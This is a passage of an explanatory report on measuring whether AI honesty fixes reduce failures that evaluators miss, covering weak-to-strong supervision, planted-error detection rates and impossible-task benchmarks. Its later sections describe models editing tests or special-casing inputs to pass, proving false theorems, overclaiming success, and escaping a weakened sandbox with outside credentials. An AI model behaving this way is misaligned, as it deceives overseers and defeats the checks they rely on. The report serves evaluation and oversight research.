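If the three accuracies were 70%, 60% and 80%, the large model would recover half the gap. A model that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. The researchers hoped for more because a large model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do.

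The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On standard language tasks, they recovered about 25% of the gap when the difference in size between supervisor and large model was widest. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. But on data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the large models usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three tasks tested, that one is the closest to training an honesty fix.

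The large models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the small model's labels more often than those labels were correct. Among the supervised models, larger ones copied fewer mistakes.

One objection is that these experiments reproduce a gap in ability but not an incentive to please the supervisor. The large model learned to classify examples or choose chess moves. It never wrote anything for its supervisor to approve, so training could not reward flattery or an exaggerated report. Burns and colleagues studied how well reward models learn from weak labels, but not what happens when another model is then trained against them.

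Human raters also make different errors from small models. Both mislabel examples that are too hard for them to judge, but human raters may also favour answers that agree with them. A capable model could easily learn this preference because it follows a simple pattern. In early tests with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that large models improved on their supervisors more when the errors were hard to imitate. They also warn that future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour, which could make human errors easier to copy than a small model's. A good result with a weak model as supervisor may therefore overstate how well the same method would work with human raters.

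Researchers can partly answer the objection by giving the weak model a known preference for agreement and having the strong model write answers for the weak model's approval. This setup would resemble the programmed evaluators described earlier, except that the weak model would also make mistakes because it lacks knowledge.

Some recent studies replace the experts as well. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way for non-experts to specify a website by answering small multiple-choice questions, with "don't know" as an option. In the main tests, one model played the user and another checked the finished specification against a list of requirements. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requirements met rose from 35.9% after an ordinary conversation to 55.4%. The paper presents this as a 54% improvement, but Google's coding tool met 46.4% without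 any conversation, so the gain over the better alternative was about 19%. The researchers also ran smaller tests with human users and judges. Splitting a judgment into small questions could help raters of long answers, but using a model as the final judge brings back the errors that expert grading is meant to catch.

### Testing an honesty fix

To test an honesty fix in this way, a developer has to restore the training step that Bowman and colleagues left out:

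1. Non-experts label a set of the model's answers under the conditions that the developer's usual raters work in. They get no help from experts or from anything that experts have written for the task.
2. The developer trains the fix on those labels alone. It also uses only non-expert verdicts to decide when to stop training and which version to keep.
3. The developer trains another copy of the original model in the same way, but on expert labels for the same answers.
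4. Experts grade new answers from the unfixed model and both trained models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The non-experts rate these answers too, so that the developer can count the failures they approve.

The rule in step 2 about when to stop training is easy to break by accident. When Burns and colleagues used correct labels to choose when to stop, the share of the gap recovered rose by around 5 percentage points on the reward-model task and 15 on the language tasks. A developer who lets expert grades influence this choice is no longer testing non-expert supervision.

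The main result is the share of the expert-trained improvement that the non-expert fix recovers. If H is the rate of hidden failures, then

recovered share = (H of unfixed model − H of non-expert fix) / (H of unfixed model − H of expert-trained model).

Unlike the measure used by Burns and colleagues, this one starts from the unfixed model and not from the supervisor's own accuracy. A developer can calculate it for visible failures or all failures as well. Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers:

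| | Unfixed model | Non-expert fix | Expert-trained model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| Visible failures | 120 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Hidden failures | 80 | 70 | 30 | 20% |

Measured by total errors, the non-expert fix achieves two thirds of the improvement that expert labels would have. But nearly all of that improvement is in failures the raters could already see. Training on expert labels removes 50 hidden failures, while the non-expert fix removes only 10. Since the same model and training method removed the other 40 with better labels, the shortfall probably comes from the non-experts' labels and not from a lack of knowledge in the model.

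Even the ten hidden failures that disappeared would show that the fix had generalised from errors the labellers caught to some they missed, because the non-experts' labels reward such failures. If hidden failures rose instead, the recovered share would be negative.

Small differences like this are hard to measure. If each model answered a separate random sample of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the drop from 80 to 70 would run from about −13 to 33, so the developer couldn't be sure that hidden failures had fallen. Giving every model the same questions usually narrows the interval. The share is also unstable when expert labels bring little improvement, because its denominator is then close to zero. A developer should therefore report all three failure rates along with the share.

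The graders don't always have to be specialists. In the QuALITY task, the main difference between participants and the people who set the standard was reading time. In a test of overclaiming, the difference could instead be what each group sees: labellers would read only a coding agent's closing report, while graders would also read the log of what it did. A fix that still reduced false reports would have made the agent more honest about steps its supervisors never saw.

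### Helping the non-experts

Developers could try to increase the recovered share by giving non-experts better tools, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

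The main study gave people much more time. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

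The suggestions did not help. People who received them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone answered 75% correctly, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers without any research.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote that the "only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. GPT-4's suggestions may have been too weak to overcome it. For the questions GPT-4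 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Raters could therefore approve an overclaimed report more confidently after checking it than before. More time and internet access won't necessarily reveal hidden failures. But the study tested simple help on questions far outside people's knowledge, and Recchia and colleagues say it provides little evidence about stronger methods, such as multi-round debates.

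### Combining people and AI raters

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), working at Google DeepMind, got better results in *Human-AI Complementarity* by using people only where the AI was unsure. Their raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate, and the researchers compared the verdicts with labels from higher-quality human raters. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed with that verdict.

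The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the human raters could see web pages and quotations that the AI had found.

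People's accuracy depended heavily on what the AI showed them. The researchers compared nine kinds of help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, they raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, they did no harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people even more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

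In a later round, the quotations no longer helped. People from the same pool had become better at the task, and unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise to 91.3%, because that experiment was open to people who had taken part before. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so the combined scores are probably slightly too high.

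Both studies suggest that raters should see evidence before they see another AI's opinion of it. This can only partly prevent bias in tests of an honesty fix, because raters still have to read the answer they are judging, and a persuasive answer can bias them by itself.

The combined method also makes most of its errors on sentences where the AI is confident and no person's verdict counts. The published figures imply that about 167 of the 1,918 final verdicts were wrong, and that about 125 of those were on such sentences. If a developer used this method to label training data, a model could learn to make the kinds of false claims that the AI rater confidently approves. Overall accuracy would not show how often this happened.

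### Where experts run out

A sandwiching experiment needs a subject in which experts can reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels for studies like theirs to become harder to collect, and think good labels may already be unavailable for some questions, such as those about moral reasoning. If the experts miss errors too, both trained models may look better than they are, and the recovered share can be too high or too low.

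The experiment also tests a procedure rather than a finished product, and its result applies to the particular labellers, tools, instructions and training methods used. A commercial model has usually learned from several kinds of feedback, and its developer may have changed the raters' instructions many times. A high recovered share would be a reason to adopt the procedure, but the developer would still have to check the released model with a held-out set. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

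Success in one subject may not carry over to another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models trained on labels from weaker models. On the kind of data used in training, the best method did as well as training on gold labels. On new kinds of data, it fell 5.45 percentage points short of a model trained on gold labels for that data. A model trained on gold labels from the original data fell 5.22 points short, so most of the shortfall had little to do with weak labels. Training on expert labels in one field therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment in another.

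Scalable oversight is ultimately meant for the hardest case, work that no expert can grade. A developer would have to assume that the recovered share stays high on such work, and could test this only indirectly. For example, it could sort the gradable questions by how long experts take to settle them and check whether the share falls as the questions get harder.

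## Errors planted in outputs to measure what evaluators miss

Developers can test their evaluators by planting errors in the model's outputs. This works even when no expert can grade an output completely, because whoever inserts an error knows it is there. Developers take a sample of outputs, insert an error into some of them, and leave the rest untouched. The usual raters or AI judges then assess the whole mixed set under their normal instructions and time limits. The share of planted errors they catch estimates the detection rate d.

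To test whether evaluators catch overclaiming, a developer could take a coding agent's honest report and delete the sentence admitting that one step failed. To test whether they catch sycophancy, it could replace a friendly correction with an equally friendly endorsement of the user's mistake. These tests measure how well evaluators catch errors, not how honest the model is. The developer has to remove the altered outputs before using the ratings in training, or it would reward the model for planted errors that evaluators approved. The next section covers a different test, which plants errors in the material a model receives to see whether the model reports them.

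Evaluators sometimes reject an output for a reason unrelated to the planted error, so the developer also needs their ratings of the unaltered versions for comparison. Suppose evaluators reject 70% of the altered outputs and 20% of the same outputs without the planted errors. If the unrelated rejections are independent of the planted errors, evaluators caught about 63% of the planted errors, or (70 − 20) / (100 − 20).

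### From planted errors to missed ones

The detection rate lets a developer estimate how many of the model's own errors the evaluators missed. Suppose raters find 30 of 40 planted errors, a rate of 75%. In the same outputs they also find 60 natural errors, meaning errors that the model made itself. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, these 60 are 75% of the total. The outputs then contain about 60 / 0.75 = 80 natural errors, of which raters missed 20. In general,

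hidden failures = visible failures × (1 − d) / d.

This is called a seeding estimate. With only 40 planted errors it is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 60% to 86%. The number of missed errors could therefore be from 10 to 40, and chance variation in the count of 60 would widen that range further. If evaluators caught 300 of 400 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 16 to 25.

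The 60 natural errors also have to be real. If ten were false alarms, the estimate would be 50 / 0.75, or about 67 errors in all, with 17 missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure how many the checker caught, and they reviewed the issues it had flagged in 60 other papers to measure how many were genuine.

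### Two reviewers instead of planted errors

A developer can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, if two reviewers independently check the same outputs. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose reviewer A finds 60 real errors, reviewer B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found 30 of A's 60 errors, which is half. If B finds half of all errors, then B's 50 imply a total of 100:

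total errors = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 20 remain. This estimate only works if B is no better at finding the errors A found than at finding the rest.

### Why both estimates are often too low

Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, so using them to estimate how many natural errors raters miss can give too low a number. Suppose raters catch 75% of the planted errors and find 60 natural ones. If they caught natural errors at the same rate, there would be 80 in total, and they would have missed 20. But if they caught only 50% of the natural errors, there were 120, and they missed 60.

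Capture-recapture fails in a similar way when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose the outputs in the example contain another 40 errors that neither reviewer can recognise. The reviewers' counts and the overlap between them stay the same, so the estimate is still 20 missed errors when the true number is 60.

This can happen even when reviewers aren't completely blind to an error. Suppose 50 errors are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while another 50 are hard and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer then finds 50 errors in total. On average they have 41 in common, almost all of them easy, so the formula estimates 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 errors. Together they found 59, so they appear to have missed two, but they actually missed 41.

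| Situation | Estimated missed errors | Actual missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors as hard to find as natural ones | 20 | 20 |
| Raters catch 75% of planted errors but 50% of natural ones | 20 | 60 |
| Two reviewers who find errors independently | 20 | 20 |
| The same reviewers, plus 40 errors that neither can see | 20 | 60 |
| Two reviewers who both find easy errors and miss hard ones | 2 | 41 |

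The estimates can also be too high, for example if the planted errors are unusually subtle or if the reviewers have different specialties and so find few of the same errors. But underestimates are a bigger concern for a developer testing an honesty fix, because the failures that stay hidden are the ones that are hard to spot.

### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Medical journals planted errors in papers to test their reviewers long before people rated chatbots. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the weaknesses.

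The researchers divided the reviewers into five groups to test whether hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports would help. Neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses reviewers found. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study, and it did about as well as the others. This is weak evidence that telling raters about a test doesn't much affect how they do, although nearly half of the reviewers never sent a report.

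Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, report a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Every reviewer received the same three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Some reviewers were trained between papers, either face to face or with a self-taught package, but this had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

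Reviewers who recommended accepting or revising the papers missed more errors than those who recommended rejection. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted its biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments. For every paper, fewer than 40% of the other reviewers had spotted it. An overall detection rate can therefore hide large differences between evaluators.

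These experiments probably undercount the errors reviewers noticed, because reviewers write down only the flaws they think are worth mentioning, and someone who has already found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. A developer can avoid this problem by planting only one error in each output.

### Misleading summaries and altered code

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used planted errors to test whether AI critics could help human raters. Workers wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other workers then looked for problems, with or without eight criticisms from a language model. The person who had planted the flaw checked whether the other workers had found it.

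Workers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms, each with a standard error of about five points. Workers who saw the criticisms also reported more problems in every type of summary, but they might have been accepting bad criticisms. Natural errors could not rule this out, but the planted flaws were known, so the rise in their detection showed that at least part of the improvement was real.

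OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were supposed to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, a rule that made the bugs noticeably subtler. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than did human reviewers from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

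The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe than a set of natural bugs from the same source. But a rater had already caught those natural bugs, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether planted errors are harder or easier to find than the bugs that raters had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for those missed errors directly by running CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without criticisms gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

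The experiment found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI's raters had passed, but neither percentage measures how often raters miss errors. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and it excludes errors that the critic also missed. Some reviewers may also have accepted wrong criticisms, since the critic sometimes invented bugs. Still, a developer could use a new critic this way to find hidden failures and then plant similar ones.

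### Wrong scores shown to experts

In a more recent experiment, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the verdicts of an AI judge. Their paper, *EduPanel*, describes a system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and explanations, said how much they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings.

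The researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points. They later discarded eight of these because planted errors had to be ones experts could verify from the video. Of the remaining 26, nine were too generous and 17 too harsh. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. If they objected to planted scores for unrelated reasons at that same 10% rate, they caught the planted error in about 38% of cases. They did somewhat better on excessive praise (51%) than on excessive criticism (40%). The size of the error mattered more. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so a different mix of error sizes could have raised or lowered the overall rate.

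Catching an error also had little effect on whether the experts changed their own ratings. They changed 21% of them after seeing a planted score and 17% after seeing a correct one. A developer should therefore count a catch only if it appears in the verdict used in training, because a rater who doubts an answer but still approves it rewards the model for the error.

The study also contains a natural example of a shared blind spot. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Any capture-recapture estimate based on those experts would have missed this error.

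### Known errors and AI reviewers

AI judges cost little to run, so they can be tested on far more planted errors, and the results vary widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They used one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies, each with at most four errors. Some errors were subtle, such as a number in the abstract that differed from the main text in the second decimal place. Others were blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

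The best of the 12 AI reviewers caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, while the worst caught less than 3%. Nearly all caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. On the clean copies, most had false-positive rates below 10%. Retrieving the cited papers helped in astrophysics, where the one system that always had to do so caught 47% of the errors about what those papers said, and no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better.

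Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made them harder to find by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30.

Together, the 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all of them, based on their individual scores, so they should have found all 100. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system flagged that anything might be missing. Agents often overclaim by omission too, because they can leave out a failed step without writing anything false.

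Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper and found no additional errors. Two runs of the same AI judge therefore can't serve as two reviewers. If both runs find the same 71 errors, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, which implies that no errors are missing even though both runs missed 29.

An AI judge can also claim to have checked something it got wrong. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025), researchers planted errors in tables of facts that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a language model to review the tables. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. A developer who read only the model's feedback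 might have taken these citations as evidence of careful checking.

### Making planted errors resemble natural ones

In Litvak's view, the main limitation of his test is that it is unknown how closely planted errors match natural ones. With an honesty fix, there is reason to expect a mismatch, because training on ratings favours errors that the evaluators approve, while a person who plants errors usually doesn't know what those evaluators overlook. The planted errors will then be too easy to catch, even if they look realistic.

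The most realistic errors are those the model made itself. A developer can give the model questions with known answers, keep its wrong responses, and mix them into the outputs that raters normally see. This works less well if questions with known answers are also unusually easy to check. For other tasks, someone has to write the errors. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to write them, because a trained model's mistakes may be closer to a model's usual ones than a paid contractor's would be. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI agents to write errors and automatically checked every edit. The mathematics errors in the FindTheFlaws datasets also came from a model.

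The estimate also depends on the mix of error types. Suppose 20 of the 40 planted errors are false statements, of which raters catch 18, and 20 are omissions, of which they catch 12. The overall catch rate is still 75%. But if the 60 natural errors that raters found were 18 false statements and 42 omissions, the estimated totals are 18 / 0.9 = 20 and 42 / 0.6 = 70. That makes 90 natural errors, with 30 missed instead of the 20 that the overall rate implies. Litvak proposes this kind of correction for estimating how common each type of error is in real papers. He notes that it fails for types that no system can catch, because there are no detections to scale up.

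Planted errors should also be about as rare as natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer a tool for looking up individual lines in companies' financial statements, and told it how common errors were. The reviewer looked up more lines when the stated error rate was higher. In a separate test, it caught 32% of planted errors when it could make one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Human raters who keep finding errors may also start checking more carefully, and the test would then overstate how well they normally check. Keeping planted errors rare does require more outputs. At one planted error in every 50 outputs, a test with 400 planted errors needs 20,000 outputs.

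Before using the errors, the developer should confirm that each one is a real error, since evaluators who approve a harmless edit haven't missed anything. The developer should also check that the editing left no traces. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, and found that small models struggled. Selecting only the errors that an evaluator tends to miss, as the CriticGPT contractors did, gives a harder test for comparing evaluators. But the detection rate then depends on how strict the selection was, so the developer can't use it to estimate natural errors.

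Where experts are available, they can check whether the planted errors were hard enough. Suppose the 60 natural errors in the seeding example came from 60 of 1,000 outputs, and raters approved the other 940. If the raters missed 20 errors, experts who examine 300 of the approved outputs should find about six. If the experts find about 19, the raters missed closer to 60, and the planted errors were too easy.

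### Measuring again after a fix

Reusing a detection rate from before a fix can be very misleading. After fix B in the first section, raters caught only 20 failures. A developer who assumed the old detection rate of 60% still held would calculate 20 / 0.6, or about 33 failures in total, with 13 missed. The developer would conclude that hidden failures had fallen by more than 80%, when they had risen from 80 to 90.

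To discover that the rate had dropped to 18%, the developer needs to plant new errors that resemble the fixed model's mistakes in tone, level of detail and what they tend to leave out. Inserting old errors into new outputs may not be enough, because training can also change how a model presents a wrong answer, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

The developer should still show evaluators some of the old planted errors, to separate two possible causes of a lower catch rate. If evaluators catch 60% of the old errors, as before, but only 18% of the new ones, the errors have become harder to see. If they now catch fewer of the old ones too, the evaluators have changed, perhaps because the developer hired new raters or retrained the reward model. To avoid testing people's memory, the developer should use old errors that these raters haven't seen.

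Low detection rates also require larger samples. With 20 visible failures, a detection rate of 18% implies about 91 hidden ones, while 25% implies 60 and 12% implies 147. If the developer planted 100 errors and raters caught 18, the confidence interval for the detection rate would include both 12% and 25%, so the developer could not tell whether hidden failures had risen or fallen from the original 80.

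## Tasks built so that the honest answer is known in advance

A developer can also test the model itself by putting the flaw in the task instead of the output. For example, the developer can ask about an image that isn't attached, request a proof of a false theorem, or assign a programming task whose tests contradict its instructions. The developer then knows the honest answer before the model replies. If the model describes the image, claims to prove the theorem, or reports that it finished the programming task, it must be wrong, however convincing the reply looks.

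A judge still has to decide what the reply claims, but that is much easier than finding an error in it. For example, a judge who knows a theorem is false doesn't need to find the faulty step in the proof. The developer can therefore count failures that its training evaluators would approve, including some that an expert might miss.

### Missing images and false theorems

When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI also reported a test in which it removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

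That is a large improvement, but the failure is easy to spot because anyone who looks at the prompt can see that it has no image. The result is therefore only weak evidence about failures that evaluators would approve.

A false theorem is much harder to recognise. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from that year's mathematics competitions. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and asked it to write a false but plausible version. One problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference was 40, which is wrong. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked every altered problem, improved the wording, and threw out those that were meaningless or too easy to spot, leaving 504.

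GPT-5 gave a "proof" of the false statement in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%. An AI judge that could see both the original problem and the false version classified the replies. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 95% of the 250 replies they had labelled by hand.

A judge without this information did much worse. In one experiment, models wrote four answers to each problem and then judged which was best, which reduced false proofs by 5.4 percentage points for one model and 8.6 for another. The reduction would have been far larger if the judge had chosen an honest answer whenever one of the four was honest. These are fairly pure cases of hidden failure, because the model could produce an honest answer but, as judge, often chose a false proof instead.

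Petrov and colleagues also tested two honesty fixes. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem before solving it reduced its rate of false proofs by 34.1 percentage points. But most of this gain came from replies that proved the correct theorem without telling the user that the stated one was false. The benchmark counts such replies as non-sycophantic, although the user may still believe the false statement. The second fix, retraining a small model on about 13,000 examples of good behaviour, only reduced its rate of false proofs from 55.6% to 51.0%.

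### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, applied the same idea to coding. They took 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in large open-source projects. They then altered the tests that check the programs in one of two ways:

- A one-off change gives a single test the wrong expected answer. If the instructions imply that the answer is 2, the test demands 3.
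- A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the program has to return both 2 and 3 for the same input.

The model was told to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so any model whose program passed all the tests must have broken its instructions. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer the second time. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a one-off change and 54% of those with a conflicting one, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with a one-off change.

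The gold label is reliable only if the altered tests are impossible to pass honestly. A language model wrote these tests, and some were possible to pass. On SWE-bench, the researchers ran each set of tests on the known correct solution and on the unchanged code. At least one of the two passed 8.8% of the one-off sets and 3.4% of the conflicting sets, so the researchers removed those sets. Otherwise an honest solution, or no solution at all, could have counted as cheating. They could not run this check on the short problems, which have no standard solutions.

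Cheating also differs somewhat from overclaiming. A model that games a test and says so has broken an instruction but has not misled anyone. The benchmark does not count overclaiming by a model that fails the tests and reports success, so a developer evaluating an honesty fix would need to read the final reports as well as run the tests.

The wording of the instructions can greatly affect how often a model cheats. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one with an instruction to stop if a test was wrong. Such instructions don't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a 2025 result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and just as often when the prompt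 included a request not to cheat. A developer comparing a model before and after a fix has to keep the prompt identical, because a change in the prompt may itself change the results.

### Impossible tasks in system cards

Anthropic reports results on impossible tasks in its system cards. Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research cites a cheating rate of about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview when the instructions clearly prohibited cheating, and describes this as similar to earlier models. *Reward Hacking*, part of an online summary of the card, gives these rates:

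| | Coding, neutral prompt | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use, neutral prompt | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The 20% figure is correct for coding, but the rate for Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as high under the same instruction. The difference was much larger on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. Greenblatt's broader concern still has some support, since a model that cheats on one in five impossible coding tasks after being clearly told not to is far from reliable.

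Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a related test of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model's actions. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

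The 3.1% figure can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 20%, because the tasks and the forbidden behaviour are different. The new test also counts actions rather than reports, so a model that stayed inside the sandbox and then falsely claimed to have solved the problem would have passed.

### Making the flaw harder to see

Most of these tests have a single level of difficulty for the evaluator. To find out whether a fix also works on hidden failures, a developer can write several versions of the same flaw, from obvious to hard to notice. Suppose the task is to summarise a company's sales for the year from a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet could be missing, contain headings but no figures, cover the wrong year, or stop in the middle of November. A confident summary of the full year would be wrong in every case.

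The developer would then proceed as follows:

1. Collect confident but wrong summaries at each level, from the model before and after the fix.
2. Mix them with honest ones and give them to the training evaluators, who rate them under their normal conditions. The share of wrong summaries they reject is the detection rate for that level.
3. Run both versions of the model on new tasks at each level, and count failures using the known answers.
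4. Plot the reduction in failures against the detection rate.

This table uses invented figures to show two possible results, assuming that detection rates are the same before and after the fix.

| Flaw in the spreadsheet | Evaluators catch | Failures before | After narrow fix | After general fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing altogether | 95% | 40% | 4% | 12% |
| Headings only | 70% | 40% | 12% | 13% |
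| Wrong year | 30% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| Stops in November | 5% | 40% | 40% | 16% |

The narrow fix removes 90% of failures where evaluators catch nearly everything, and none where they catch almost nothing. The general fix removes between 60% and 70% at every level. If the four flaws are equally common, the failures that evaluators see fall from 20% of all summaries to about 6% under either fix, with the narrow one slightly ahead. Hidden failures also start at 20%, but they fall to only 15.7% under the narrow fix, compared with 7.4% under the general one. A developer that tested only the missing spreadsheet would choose the narrow fix, even though it leaves about twice as many hidden failures.

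A flaw that is hard for evaluators to see is usually hard for the model to see too. If a fix's effect vanishes at the bottom of the table, the model may have learned to be honest only where it might be caught, or it may never have noticed the missing weeks. One way to separate these explanations is to change what evaluators see without changing what the model sees. For example, an agent's script could print the same error message either to a file that raters receive or to a log that they don't, with the agent reading both. If the agent, after the fix, reports the error only when raters also receive it, its failure to report the error in the log can't be due to not noticing it.

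Published results allow a rough version of the comparison. Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to act as monitors and identify the cheating. The GPT-5 figures are for tasks with conflicting tests.

| | Short problems | Large code bases |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that the monitors caught | 86–89% | 42–65% |
| GPT-5 cheating, loose prompt | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-5 cheating, strict prompt | 1% | 54% |
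| Relative reduction | 99% | 18% |

The strict prompt worked almost perfectly on tasks where cheating was easy to detect and rather poorly on tasks where it was hard to detect. A narrow fix would produce this pattern. But the two sets of tasks also differ in length, available tools and how hard the faulty test is to notice, and the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. The monitors were also not the evaluators used to train GPT-5.

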